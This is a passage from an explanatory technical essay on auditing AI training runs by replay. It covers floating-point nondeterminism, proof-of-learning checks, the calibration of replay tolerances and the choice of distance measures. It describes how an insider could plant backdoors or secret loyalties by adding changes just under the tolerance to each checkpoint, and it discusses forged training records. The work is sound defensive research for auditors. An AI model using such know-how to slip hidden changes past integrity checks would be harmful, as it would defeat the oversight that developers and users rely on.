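# Whether deliberate tampering can hide within the tolerance of a replayed training run

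## Why a replayed training run differs from the original

A neural network is a mathematical function whose output depends on its input and on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training searches for good values of those weights through a long series of small corrections. Replaying a training run means repeating those corrections from the same starting point and with the same data, then comparing the resulting weights with the original ones. A match is strong evidence that the declared training produced the model. But two honest runs often produce slightly different weights, so whoever compares them has to decide how large a difference to accept.

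### Training as a series of steps

Each correction is a gradient step. The computer takes a batch of training examples, measures how badly the model does on them with a number called the loss, and works out the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest. It then moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, write the step as

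Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η ∇L(Wᵢ₋₁)

where Wᵢ stands for all the weights after step i, L for the average loss over the batch, and η (the learning rate) for how far the weights move. Each step begins from the weights that the previous step left behind, so a small discrepancy in one step carries over into every later one.

Training teams save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals, partly so that they can resume after a hardware failure. The steps between two consecutive checkpoints form a segment. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) at the company Gensyn trained a language model with 1.61 billion weights and released a checkpoint for every 100 steps in *OPEN-1B*. With a checkpoint, the batches that came after it and the training settings, a second team can replay one segment without repeating the rest of the run. The trainer is the person or team that ran the original training. The auditor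 is the independent party that re-runs some or all of it and compares the results.

### Why a second team would replay a run

Somebody with access to the training could secretly change how the model behaves. Insiders don't have to break in as an outside attacker would, and the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) points out that their legitimate access makes it easier to plant triggers or poison the training data. The report mentions an intern who allegedly sabotaged model training by modifying code, though little is public about the incident. Senior staff may be even better placed to tamper. The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* singles out executives and technical leads, who can reach the training infrastructure directly and bypass monitoring. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), even leading developers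 acknowledge that their security could not currently stop a sophisticated insider, such as one working with a foreign intelligence service.

Such a person might plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Or they might make a goal change, deliberately altering what the model tends to pursue or favour across many inputs, with or without a trigger. A particularly worrying goal change is a secret loyalty, in which the model advances the interests of a specific person or organisation and nobody discloses this to its users or auditors. According to Policy Gradients, a publication on AI policy, a secretly loyal model differs from a backdoored one because it serves its beneficiary whenever an opportunity arises, rather than only when a specific condition is met.

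Testing the finished model may not reveal either one. Researchers can already train open-weight models to have secret loyalties that survive audits of the model's outputs alone, according to the position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* therefore recommends that developers also scrutinise the training data and code. But clean data and code prove little if the weights came from something else. A replay checks whether the declared data and code produced the actual weights.

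Customers who pay another company to train a model have the same problem. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) imagine an education start-up whose hired trainer adds data that spreads misinformation, plants a backdoor that pushes a political agenda on certain prompts, or trains for less time than agreed. They propose that an auditor repeat the training, and show at which step the trainer departed from it.

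### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store weights as floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. The FP32 format uses 32 bits, 23 of them for the digits after the binary point. BF16 uses 16 bits, only 7 of them for those digits. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring FP32 values are 2⁻²³ (about 0.00000012) apart, and neighbouring BF16 values are 2⁻⁷ (0.0078125) apart. The gap doubles at each power of two. Many training runs use both formats. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes the standard arrangement for the later stages of language-model training, in which the software keeps a master copy of the weights in FP32 and does most of the heavy calculation in BF16.

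After every floating-point addition, the computer rounds the result to the nearest value that the format can hold. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c), although the two are equal in ordinary arithmetic.

An example from Srivastava and colleagues shows how this happens, using a = 10.02, b = 13.162813186645508 and c = 0.2. In FP32, (a + b) + c gives 23.3828144, while (a + c) + b gives 23.3828125. These are neighbouring FP32 values, less than two millionths apart. The nearest values in FP16, another 16-bit format, are 23.375 and 23.390625. The second sum lies exactly halfway between them, and the tie-breaking rule rounds it down to 23.375. The first lies just above halfway and rounds up to 23.390625, so rounding to FP16 makes the gap about 8,000 times larger. Rounding magnifies small differences only occasionally and hides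 most of them. In the other example that Srivastava and colleagues give, which uses 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, the two FP32 sums also differ but round to the same FP16 value.

The same thing happens between two real machines. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, filled a 100 × 100 matrix with the value 0.01 and computed the sum of the squares of all 10,000 entries on two NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs). The exact answer is 1. An A100 returned 0.99999994, which is the first FP32 number below 1, and the newer H100 returned 0.99999905, which is the sixteenth. The two GPUs ran different multiplication routines, which grouped the terms differently.

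Neither GPU had malfunctioned. NVIDIA's white paper *Floating Point and IEEE 754 Compliance for NVIDIA GPUs* works through a similar sum of three numbers and notes that both answers comply with the international standard for floating-point arithmetic. An auditor therefore cannot treat a difference in the last digits as a sign that one side made a mistake.

### Where the differences come from

Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication, which consists of long sums of products. A GPU divides each sum among many threads that run at once. In *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe three levels of addition. Each thread adds up the values it holds, the threads in a group of 32 combine their partial sums, and the groups then combine theirs. Changing the number of threads, or how many values each thread holds, changes the order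 in which numbers are added. They find that this order affects the final bits more than any other factor. Some routines use atomic additions, where each thread adds its partial sum to a shared total as soon as that sum is ready, so the order depends on timing.

The result also depends on which kernel the GPU uses. A kernel is a small program that a GPU runs for one operation, and a library may hold many kernels for the same multiplication, each splitting up the sum differently. Some software times several kernels and keeps the fastest, a practice called autotuning. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, cite earlier work that traced deviations in neural-network outputs to autotuning. NVIDIA's main matrix library chooses a kernel based on the dimensions of the problem, using rules the company does not publish. An auditor who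 splits a batch into smaller pieces to fit a smaller GPU may therefore get a different kernel without asking for one. Yang and colleagues add that a driver update can change the final bits even when the program stays the same.

Hardware can also compute a × b + c in two ways. A fused multiply-add rounds once, at the end, while separate instructions round after the multiplication and again after the addition. NVIDIA's white paper illustrates the difference with x² − 1 for x = 1.0008, keeping four digits after the decimal point at each rounding. The fused version gives 1.6006 × 10⁻³ and the separate version gives 1.6000 × 10⁻³. Compilers choose between the two differently for different hardware.

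Subnormal numbers are values so close to zero that a floating-point format can hold them only with reduced precision. Some processors calculate with them, and others replace them with zero to save time. Donaghy and colleagues report that Apple's GPUs discard them, while CPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs keep them by default.

Training also uses random numbers, for instance to shuffle examples or temporarily switch off parts of the network. A random-number generator starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence only on the same generator. A CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different sequences from one seed.

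Large runs require further addition because many GPUs share each batch. Each GPU computes a gradient on its part of the batch, and the cluster averages the results over the network. Donaghy and colleagues trained on six machines with eight GPUs each, which added gradients first within each GPU, then across the GPUs in each machine, and finally across machines. An auditor with a single GPU will add the same gradients in a different order unless the replay software reproduces the cluster's order. Changing the number of GPUs can also change the order of the batches, because in conventional data loaders that order depends on the number of workers.

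Different random draws or batches are more serious than the other causes because they change the calculation itself, while the others only change how it is rounded. A tolerance wide enough to cover them would be of little use, so the trainer and auditor need to agree on batches and random draws before they compare any weights.

### Repeatability on one machine and agreement across machines

A computation is repeatable if the same machine, with the same software and settings, returns the same bits every time. Agreement across hardware is a stronger property because it also requires different machines to return the same bits as each other. *Controlling Floating-Point Determinism in NVIDIA CCCL* describes a summation routine that lets programmers choose no guarantee, identical results on one GPU, or identical results on different GPUs. The second setting replaces atomic additions with a fixed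 sequence of partial sums. The table shows which causes of difference can appear in each situation when the software takes no special precautions.

| Cause | Same machine, repeated run | Different hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic additions | Yes, because timing varies | Yes |
| Autotuned choice of kernel | Yes, if the software repeats its timing tests | Yes |
| Fixed but hardware-specific order of addition | No | Yes |
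| Fused or separate multiply-add | No, with the same compiled program | Yes |
| Treatment of subnormal numbers | No, with the same settings | Yes |
| Random-number generator, same seed | No, in the same environment | Yes |
| Averaging across machines | Depends on the communication software | Yes, if the number or layout of GPUs changes |

Repeatability depends largely on settings. *Reproducibility* (2026), a page in the documentation of the widely used training framework PyTorch, lists options that switch off timing tests and replace nondeterministic routines with deterministic ones where these exist. Three of the four listed routines for attention, a central operation in language models, are nondeterministic by default when they compute gradients. Even with every option set, PyTorch does not guarantee identical results across its own releases or across platforms. Srivastava and colleagues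 fixed the software version, the seed and the deterministic options, and training still diverged between three types of GPU.

Researchers disagree about whether an auditor should accept any mismatch at all. Suliman and colleagues recount an argument by Baluta and colleagues that floating-point operations are deterministic, so a faithful replay should have zero error and the auditor should reject anything else. Suliman and colleagues accept this where the original hardware and software are available, but consider it unrealistic as a general rule because an auditor often has neither. Both positions seem right under the conditions they assume. The strict rule may suit audits for insider threats, since an organisation that audits its own runs could reserve some of the original machines for replays. An outside auditor usually has to accept some difference or require the trainer to use methods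 that restore exact agreement.

### The proof-of-learning check

Small differences grow over a long run. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites Summers and Dinneen's finding that changing a single bit of the initial weights leads to a vastly different final model. An auditor would therefore learn very little from replaying a run from the beginning and comparing only the final weights. Replaying short segments, each from the trainer's own checkpoint, works better because differences have fewer steps to grow.

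Jia and colleagues built their scheme, proof-of-learning, in this way. During training the trainer records the weights every k steps, along with the settings, which examples went into each batch, and a cryptographic signature of those examples. The signature stops the trainer from inventing a convenient dataset afterwards. To check a segment, the auditor

1. loads the trainer's checkpoint Wₜ;
2. confirms that the data match the recorded signatures;
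3. performs the same k steps, which gives the replayed weights W′ₜ₊ₖ;
4. accepts the segment if d(Wₜ₊ₖ, W′ₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ.

Here d measures the distance between two sets of weights, such as the square root of the summed squared differences. The tolerance δ, which Jia and colleagues call slack, is the largest distance between the trainer's weights and the replayed weights that the auditor accepts as honest. If the trainer was honest, this distance comes only from hardware and software, and is called the replay error. The leftover difference is the trainer's weights minus the replayed weights, so it also includes the direction of the mismatch.

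Jia and colleagues designed the check to catch someone who claims to have trained a model without doing the computation, so they analyzed whether a false record could take less computation to produce than real training. But an insider doesn't need to save computation. Such a person can run the whole declared training honestly, add a small change to the weights just before saving a checkpoint, and rely on the auditor to attribute the mismatch to rounding.

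Suppose that honest training on the trainer's hardware would have ended a segment at H, but the insider saves H + v instead, where v is the undeclared change. For a distance like the one above, the auditor measures at most the replay error plus the size of v. The change is certain to pass if its size is at most δ minus the replay error. With made-up numbers, if an honest replay lands 0.02 from H and the auditor accepts distances up to 0.05, any change of size 0.03 or less passes, whatever its direction. The auditor then starts the next segment from the altered checkpoint, so the next replay also includes the change and does not expose it. An insider could add a little more in each segment, although later training steps might undo some of it.

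Whether an undeclared change smaller than δ could install a working backdoor or goal change depends on how far apart the weights from honest replays end up, how closely the auditor can set δ to that distance, and how far the weights must move to change the model's behaviour in the way the insider wants. Donaghy and colleagues warn that proof-of-learning could miss a backdoor because a few data points are enough to create one. Their warning is reasonable, but a few data points may still move the weights a long way, and the check measures only how far the weights move.

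## Measuring how far honest replays differ

An auditor needs to know how large honest mismatches are before calling a mismatch suspicious. To calibrate, the auditor replays the same segment repeatedly with the same checkpoint, data and random draws, on the hardware and software that either side may use, and records how far apart the resulting weights are. Published differences range from about 10⁻⁸ after one training step of a small image classifier to, after a full training run, nearly the distance between two unrelated models. Auditors therefore need their own measurements for the model, hardware and segment length they are checking.

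### The calibration procedure

The auditor works through five steps.

1. Load the same checkpoint for every replay. It must include the optimiser's state as well as the weights, because common optimisers such as Adam keep running averages of past gradients and use them in every step.
2. Feed every replay the same batches in the same order, and confirm that the random draws match.
3. List the combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs, software version and settings that the trainer used or the auditor may use, and replay the segment on each.
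4. Measure the distance between replays for each pairing of a trainer's combination with an auditor's, and keep the results for each pairing separate.
5. Do the same for segments from different parts of the run.

The check on random draws matters even when everyone uses NVIDIA hardware and the same seed. Srivastava and colleagues compared five NVIDIA GPU types and found that they produced identical random tensors only up to 40,960 values. At 40,961 values an older GPU's output differed from the rest, and at 69,633 the RTX 2080 Ti's did too. The researchers solved the problem by generating large tensors in pieces of 40,960 values or fewer. An auditor who missed this would mistake a difference in the training procedure for rounding.

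The auditor should also run both replays in each comparison. Suliman and colleagues measured distances from the original run's recorded weights, which is fine in a laboratory where nobody has tampered with them. In a real audit, the trainer's checkpoint at the end of a segment may contain the change the auditor is looking for, which would inflate the honest distances. The checkpoint at the start can still come from the trainer, since both replays begin from it. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) goes further by having the auditor train a separate model under the declared settings and replay 50-step segments of it.

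The number of useful repeats depends on the settings. With deterministic routines switched on, Srivastava and colleagues obtained identical results from repeated runs on the same GPU type. The distance between the results from, say, an A40 and an RTX 2080 Ti is then fixed for a given segment, so the auditor learns more by replaying additional segments than by repeating the same one. With autotuning or atomic additions left on, repeats of a single segment vary.

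Calibrating for each GPU model rather than each card looks reasonable. Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, ran the same matrix products on two cards of the same NVIDIA Blackwell model, and the deterministic kernels gave bit-identical outputs on both.

### Errors after a single step

Suliman and colleagues measured one-step errors for four small networks to find out whether the effect of substituted training data would be distinguishable from rounding error. The networks were a fully connected one for tabular data (Adult), two convolutional ones for images (LeNet on MNIST and VGGmini on CIFAR-10), and one for film reviews (IMDB) that was a decoder-only transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. They trained each network with a learning rate of 0.01 and saved the weights after every step. They then loaded each checkpoint, repeated the next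 step ten times, and kept the largest L2 distance, the square-root measure mentioned earlier.

In FP32, they tried batches of 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples. Each network's error changed by at most a factor of ten across these sizes, so batch size seems to matter little. The transformer had the largest error, at most 10⁻⁶ with batches of 50. The other networks' errors were roughly ten times smaller, and LeNet's was about 10⁻⁸ with batches of 100.

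Errors were much larger when the calculation used 16-bit formats.

| Network and data | Weights | Largest error, FP16 | Largest error, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, Adult | 1,601 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.22 × 10⁻⁴ |
| LeNet, MNIST | 61,706 | 8.96 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Transformer, IMDB | 657,758 | 4.74 × 10⁻⁵ | not reported |
| VGGmini, CIFAR-10 | 5,742,986 | 7.35 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.97 × 10⁻⁴ |

BF16 keeps three fewer binary digits than FP16, so its neighbouring values are eight times as far apart. The errors of the two image networks grew by about that factor (7.4 for LeNet and 8.1 for VGGmini). The fully connected network's error grew by a factor of 29, so the number of digits doesn't fully explain the increase.

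Suliman and colleagues found no correlation between model size and error in FP32, but the 16-bit figures suggest that size may matter. If every weight is off by a similar amount, the L2 distance grows with the square root of the number of weights. Dividing the BF16 errors by that square root gives about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per weight for LeNet and 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ for VGGmini, although VGGmini has 93 times as many weights. At a similar error per weight, the distance for a model with a billion weights would be about 0.008 after one step. This is a rough extrapolation from two small image networks, and the fully connected network's error per weight is more than ten times higher.

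Errors were also larger when the replay used a different type of GPU. Suliman and colleagues trained LeNet in FP32 on an RTX 4090 or a Tesla V100, then replayed the training on the same type or the other. With autotuning on, the error was about 10⁻⁸ on the same type and 10⁻⁷ on the other, for batches of both 100 and 1,000. With deterministic settings and batches of 100, the error fell to exactly zero on the same type but rose to 10⁻⁶ on the other.

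An auditor who calibrates on only one machine can therefore set the tolerance too low. Suliman and colleagues give the example of an auditor who sees errors of 10⁻⁸ on an RTX 4090 and accepts nothing larger. An honest trainer who used a V100 could produce an error of 10⁻⁶, a hundred times the limit, and fail the audit.

### Why the error grows with the number of steps

Two replays start from identical weights, so after one step they differ only by the rounding in that step. Every later step adds new rounding and also acts on the difference that is already there. Let eₜ be the difference between the two sets of weights after t steps, with e₀ = 0. For the plain gradient step described earlier, and while the difference is small,

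eₜ₊₁ ≈ (I − ηHₜ)eₜ + zₜ₊₁

Here zₜ₊₁ is the new rounding difference, I is the identity matrix, η is the learning rate, and Hₜ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. A training step pulls the two replays together where the loss curves gently upwards, and pushes them apart where it curves downwards or so steeply upwards that the step overshoots.

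Even slight amplification can greatly increase the distance between two replays over a long segment. Suppose each step adds a rounding difference of 10⁻⁶, always in the same direction. Without amplification, the distance is 0.0001 after 100 steps and 0.001 after 1,000. If each step also enlarges the existing difference by 1%, the distance is 0.00017 after 100 steps and about 2.1 after 1,000. This growth eventually levels off, because two replays rarely end up much further apart than two separately trained models.

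Jia and colleagues treat the rounding difference as independent random noise. Under that assumption, they prove that the entropy of training, a measure of how many different paths it could take, grows in proportion to the number of steps. This helps explain why long runs are hard to reproduce. The proof does not establish how fast the distance between runs grows, which may be faster or slower than the entropy.

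Their experiments do measure distance. To compare different models on one scale, they define a normalised error:

normalised error = maxₜ d(Wₜ₊ₖ, W′ₜ₊ₖ) / d_ref

The numerator is the largest replay error over all segments of k steps. The denominator, d_ref, is the distance between two models with the same architecture and dataset that start from different random weights and see the data in different batches. A value near 1 means the replay ended about as far from the original as an unrelated model would be. Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-20, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the data) of 390 steps each, or 78,000 steps.

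| Distance measure | One step | Whole run | Whole run, deterministic routines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute differences | 0.001 | 0.974 | 0.582 |
| L2 distance | 0.001 | 0.955 | 0.569 |
| Largest difference in any weight | 0.001 | 0.769 | 0.307 |
| Cosine distance (angle only) | 0.0 | 0.914 | 0.46 |

Deterministic routines roughly halved the error over the whole run, but they slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. They gave no such reduction in error for the larger ResNet-50. Replaying shorter segments worked better. On CIFAR-10, replaying about one epoch at a time with ordinary routines gave a smaller error than replaying the whole run with deterministic ones. The learning rate had little effect on 12-step replays until Jia and colleagues raised it to 1, a rate at which training probably becomes unstable.

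The one-step figure of 0.001 may not be negligible, because d_ref reflects the effect of tens of thousands of steps and a single step may move the weights by only a small fraction of it. Nguyen and colleagues divide the replay error by the distance the weights moved during the replayed segment, so a value of 1 means that the error is as large as that movement. Their measure is more informative for short segments, while the measure of Jia and colleagues shows how close a replay is to no longer following the original run.

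### Why one figure for the whole run misleads

Srivastava and colleagues compared complete training runs on A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti GPUs. They trained ResNet-50 from random weights for 100 epochs and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, on a corpus of Shakespeare. For both, the L2 distance between models trained on different GPU types kept growing during training. They also measured the effect of shuffling the training data differently. Averaged over ten pairs of models, the distance between the weights was 1.1 when the GPU type changed and 133.2 when the data order changed. The models' outputs differed by 0.26 and 5.3 respectively.

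The difference due to hardware was thus less than 1% of the difference due to data order. Jia and colleagues found a whole-run error of about 96% of their reference distance, or 57% with deterministic routines. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since the studies used different models and settings, and Jia and colleagues' reference distance also includes the effect of different starting weights. But the gap shows that an auditor can infer little from another study's ratio. An audit also needs to compare a distance of 1.1 with the size of a deliberate change, so being small next to the effect of data order doesn't make that distance safe to ignore.

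An experiment with a language model supports the earlier point that an auditor learns little from replaying a whole run. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pretraining of an existing billion-weight model twice on H200 GPUs, using the original seed, data order and bit-identical starting weights. They then gave all the models the same kind of safety training and compared how often each one refused each of 3,212 harmful prompts. Refusal rates had a correlation of 0.984 between models that shared a single pretraining run. The correlation was 0.844 between repeats from the same seed, barely above the 0.814 between models pretrained from different seeds.

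Hardware no longer made a detectable difference by the end of pretraining. The two repeats, which shared hardware and software, agreed with each other at 0.851, and the first repeat agreed with the original at 0.839. Chang and colleagues could not distinguish the difference between these two figures from zero. The figures compare behaviour rather than weights, so they are only indirect evidence about replay distances.

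### Language models, low precision and large clusters

Leading developers have not published how far apart two honest replays of a segment end up when thousands of GPUs train a frontier model in BF16 or FP8, an 8-bit format. The available evidence comes from smaller models, individual operations and models generating text.

Alpay and Başaran measured errors in single matrix products on Blackwell GPUs. An FP8 product had a relative error of 1.58 × 10⁻³, about five times the 3.06 × 10⁻⁴ of an FP16 product. These errors are relative to a more precise calculation, so they do not measure how far two FP8 replays would differ. Two machines that round the same way can agree exactly even when both have a large error. The larger FP8 error does suggest that an auditor should not reuse a BF16 or FP16 calibration for a run that used FP8.

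The format of the saved checkpoint also affects the measured distance. Suppose a model has a billion weights of around 0.01, and two replays differ by 10⁻⁸ in each weight. If the auditor compares FP32 copies, the L2 distance is about 0.0003. BF16 values near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart, so rounding both copies to BF16 makes most weights identical but leaves roughly 160,000 of them a full BF16 step apart. The distance becomes about 0.025, nearly 80 times larger. Jia and colleagues suggest storing checkpoints in a 16-bit format to save space and report that this adds minimal error, but an auditor who wants a tight tolerance should probably still ask for the FP32 master copy.

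Reinforcement learning, a common late stage of language-model training, adds a problem because the model generates text and then trains on it. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) compared the text that BF16 models produce on different GPU types when they always choose the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word). Where outputs diverged, they did so after 65 to 208 tokens on average, in answers thousands of tokens long. Yang and colleagues add that the software that generates text and the software that trains on it can assign different probabilities to the same token. If the auditor regenerates the text during a replay, the two sides will soon be training on different data. The trainer should therefore save the generated text and its recorded probabilities, and the auditor should treat both as part of the batch.

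Some large-scale training software aims for exact repeatability instead. *CRIUgpu* (2025) notes that Megatron-LM, a framework for training language models across many GPUs, is intended to produce identical checkpoints when the same job runs twice with the same hardware and software. Yang and colleagues describe the training software of DeepSeek-V4, a Chinese frontier model, as deterministic from end to end. If these systems work as intended, replay error on the developer's own cluster should be zero, and calibration would test whether it is. An auditor with different hardware would still have to measure the replay error on that hardware.

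### Turning repeated distances into a quantile

Suppose that an auditor replays one 100-step segment in 20 separate pairs, with one replay in each pair on the trainer's GPU type and the other on the auditor's. The distances, sorted and in units of 10⁻⁴, are (with made-up numbers):

1.8, 1.9, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1, 2.1, 2.1, 2.2, 2.2, 2.3, 2.3, 2.4, 2.4, 2.5, 2.6, 2.7, 2.9, 3.3, 4.6

The 95% quantile is the smallest value with at least 95% of the distances at or below it. Here that is the nineteenth smallest of the 20 distances, 3.3 × 10⁻⁴. The auditor can use it as a starting point for this segment's tolerance.

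Twenty pairs give only a rough estimate. There is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that all 20 distances fall below the true 95% quantile. To be 95% confident that at least one distance reaches it, the auditor needs 59 pairs. The 99% quantile requires 299 pairs, or almost 60,000 training steps. Taking the largest observed distance is also unsafe, because after ten comparable honest replays, the eleventh has about a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding all of them.

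Fitting a bell curve to a few distances saves computation but can underestimate the largest ones. In the example, the mean is 2.4 and the standard deviation 0.63, so a bell curve would put the 99% quantile at 3.9, but one of the 20 distances was 4.6. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) compared single and batched matrix products over 10,000 trials and rejected a model of independent bell-curve noise for real rounding errors, because the errors had a structure that depended on the batch. This casts some doubt on the independent noise that Jia and colleagues assume in their proof.

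A small calibration sample could easily miss rare large differences in honest replays. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) compares GPU gradients with a recalculation inside a protected area of a processor, and describes the honest difference as tiny on the overwhelming majority of steps. If an unusually large difference appears, the auditor should repeat the replay before adding that difference to the sample, in case a faulty chip caused it.

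Each segment, or at least each stage of training, needs its own quantile. Suppose 20 pairs from a later segment all give distances below 0.5 × 10⁻⁴, with a 95% quantile of 0.4 × 10⁻⁴. Pooling them with the 20 distances from the earlier segment gives a 95% quantile of 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. As a threshold, this is about seven times too loose for the later segment, which leaves room for tampering, and it would also reject two of the 20 honest pairs from the earlier segment.

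Nguyen and colleagues set each auditor's tolerance at ten times the largest error in that auditor's own honest replays. For small convolutional networks, the tolerances ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 of the distance the weights moved during a segment, so the largest honest error ranged from 0.005 to 0.084 of that distance. Even with the tenfold margin, about 3% of honest runs failed the replay check. For networks of 300,000 weights, the failures disappeared when the auditor calibrated on a newly trained model. Calibrating on several runs, and on many segments of each, would make such failures less likely.

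## Choosing the distance measure and the tolerance

Calibration measures how far apart honest replays of a segment end up. Before turning those distances into a verdict, the auditor must choose the number of steps in a segment (k), a distance measure, and either one tolerance for the whole run or a separate one for each segment. The auditor should make these choices before seeing the trainer's mismatch, because a tolerance chosen afterwards could be set wide enough to accept almost any mismatch.

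### Segment length

Shorter segments allow a smaller tolerance but require more storage. The 78,000-step CIFAR-10 run described earlier needs 200 checkpoints at one per epoch, 780 at k = 100 and 7,800 at k = 10. For a model with a billion FP32 weights, a checkpoint that includes Adam's two running averages takes about 12 GB, so 7,800 of them would fill about 94 TB.

Shorter segments don't always reduce the total change that an insider could hide over a run. A run of 100 steps could be checked as one segment or as ten segments of 10 steps. If the replay error grows in proportion to the number of steps, each short segment has a tenth of the long segment's tolerance, and the ten together allow as much change as the long one. If rounding differences partly cancel and the error grows with the square root of the number of steps, each short segment has about a third of the long segment's tolerance,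 and the ten together allow about three times as much change. The total shrinks only if the error grows faster than the number of steps, as it does when training amplifies it. But to use the whole allowance, the insider has to push the weights in the same direction in every segment, which leaves a pattern that the auditor can look for.

### Why the distance measure matters

The leftover difference has one entry for each weight, and a distance measure reduces these entries to a single number. In a model with a billion weights, changing every weight by 10⁻⁶ gives an L2 (Euclidean) distance of 10⁻⁶ × √10⁹, or about 0.03. Changing a single weight by 0.03 gives the same distance. An auditor who measures only L2 distance cannot tell these changes apart, but other measures give very different values for them.

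| Change | L2 distance | Sum of absolute differences | Largest entry | Largest L2 distance in any layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ in every weight | 0.032 | 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0032 |
| 0.001 in each of 1,000 weights in one layer | 0.032 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| 0.032 in one weight | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

Rounding usually changes many weights by tiny amounts, as in the first row, so a limit on the largest change to any one weight is good at catching concentrated edits. A limit on L2 distance is better at catching edits spread over the whole model. The auditor can apply both limits. If the L2 tolerance is 0.032 and no weight may differ by more than 10⁻⁵, an insider has to alter about 10 million weights to reach the L2 limit.

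The largest entry is a noisier measure than the L2 distance because it depends on a single weight. When Jia and colleagues replayed their whole CIFAR-10 run, the uncertainty was about 7% for the largest-entry error and 0.4% for the L2 error. An auditor who relies on the largest entry therefore needs more calibration replays or a wider margin.

Angular measures compare directions and ignore lengths. The usual one is cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is too insensitive for comparing whole sets of weights. If the weights in the example are each about 0.01, their length as a vector is about 316, so a change of length 0.032 turns them by at most 0.006 degrees. The cosine distance is then about 5 × 10⁻⁹. The nearest FP32 value below 1 is 6 × 10⁻⁸ away, so a program that stores the cosine in FP32 would report a distance of exactly zero. Scaling every weight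 up by 1% doesn't change the angle at all, although it moves the weights by an L2 distance of about 3. Angles are more useful for comparing updates (how far and in which direction the weights moved during a segment), because updates are much shorter than the weights.

A failed forgery shows that the choice of distance measure can reverse the verdict on a training record. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) considers someone who has obtained a finished model and wants to claim to have trained it, which requires a false training record that passes the proof-of-learning check. The paper compares the errors from replaying its first forged record with those from replaying an honest one. The errors are expressed as fractions of the distance between independently trained models.

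| Measure | CIFAR-10, forged | CIFAR-10, honest | CIFAR-100, forged | CIFAR-100, honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute differences | 0.215 | 0.027 | 0.756 | 0.191 |
| L2 distance | 0.280 | 0.033 | 0.655 | 0.333 |
| Largest entry | 0.229 | 0.028 | 0.152 | 0.508 |
| Cosine distance | 0.076 | 0.004 | 0.135 | 0.004 |

On CIFAR-10, the forgery's error was at least eight times the honest error by every measure. On CIFAR-100, the forgery's L2 error was twice the honest error, but its largest entry was less than a third of the honest error's largest entry. An auditor who set the tolerance just above the honest error would have rejected the forgery using L2 distance but accepted it using the largest entry. Cosine distance separated the records most clearly, although its ratios of 20 and 31 overstate the advantage. For small angles, cosine distance grows with the square of the angle, so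 the angles differed by factors of only about 4.5 and 5.6.

### Separate tolerances for parts of the model

An auditor can also set a separate tolerance for each layer. A layer whose weights barely vary between honest replays then gets a small tolerance, so an insider can't hide an edit there within the larger tolerance that a noisier layer needs. In the earlier example, honest rounding produces a distance of about 0.003 in each layer, so an edit of 0.03 in one layer is about ten times the honest distance for that layer, although it hardly stands out in the total.

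The drawback is false alarms. If 100 layers each have a tolerance that 99% of honest replays meet, and their errors are independent, 63% of honest segments will fail in at least one layer. Setting each tolerance so that 99.99% of honest replays meet it would fix this, but by the calculation used earlier, the auditor would need about 30,000 pairs of replays to estimate that quantile. A method that needs fewer replays is to divide each layer's distance by the typical distance between honest replays for that layer, keep only the largest of the 100 ratios, and set a single tolerance for it.

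In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to single operations, such as one matrix multiplication, in a system that checks the outputs of a model someone else runs. They measured honest differences on four types of GPU and set each operation's tolerance from the observed quantiles. For transformers, these tolerances were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the worst-case limits derived from the rules of floating-point arithmetic. They then searched for disturbances that would change the model's answer and still pass. None succeeded against the measured tolerances, even when loosened threefold. Against the worst-case limits, up to 2.4% succeeded on Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights.

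This is good evidence for measuring tolerances rather than deriving them from theory. It is weaker evidence about training, because a disturbance to one output affects only that output, whereas an undeclared change to the weights carries over into the next segment. Checking individual operations during training would also require the trainer to save a huge volume of intermediate results, but layer-by-layer comparison needs only the checkpoints.

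### The range for the tolerance

Jia and colleagues require the tolerance to satisfy

largest replay error < δ < d_ref

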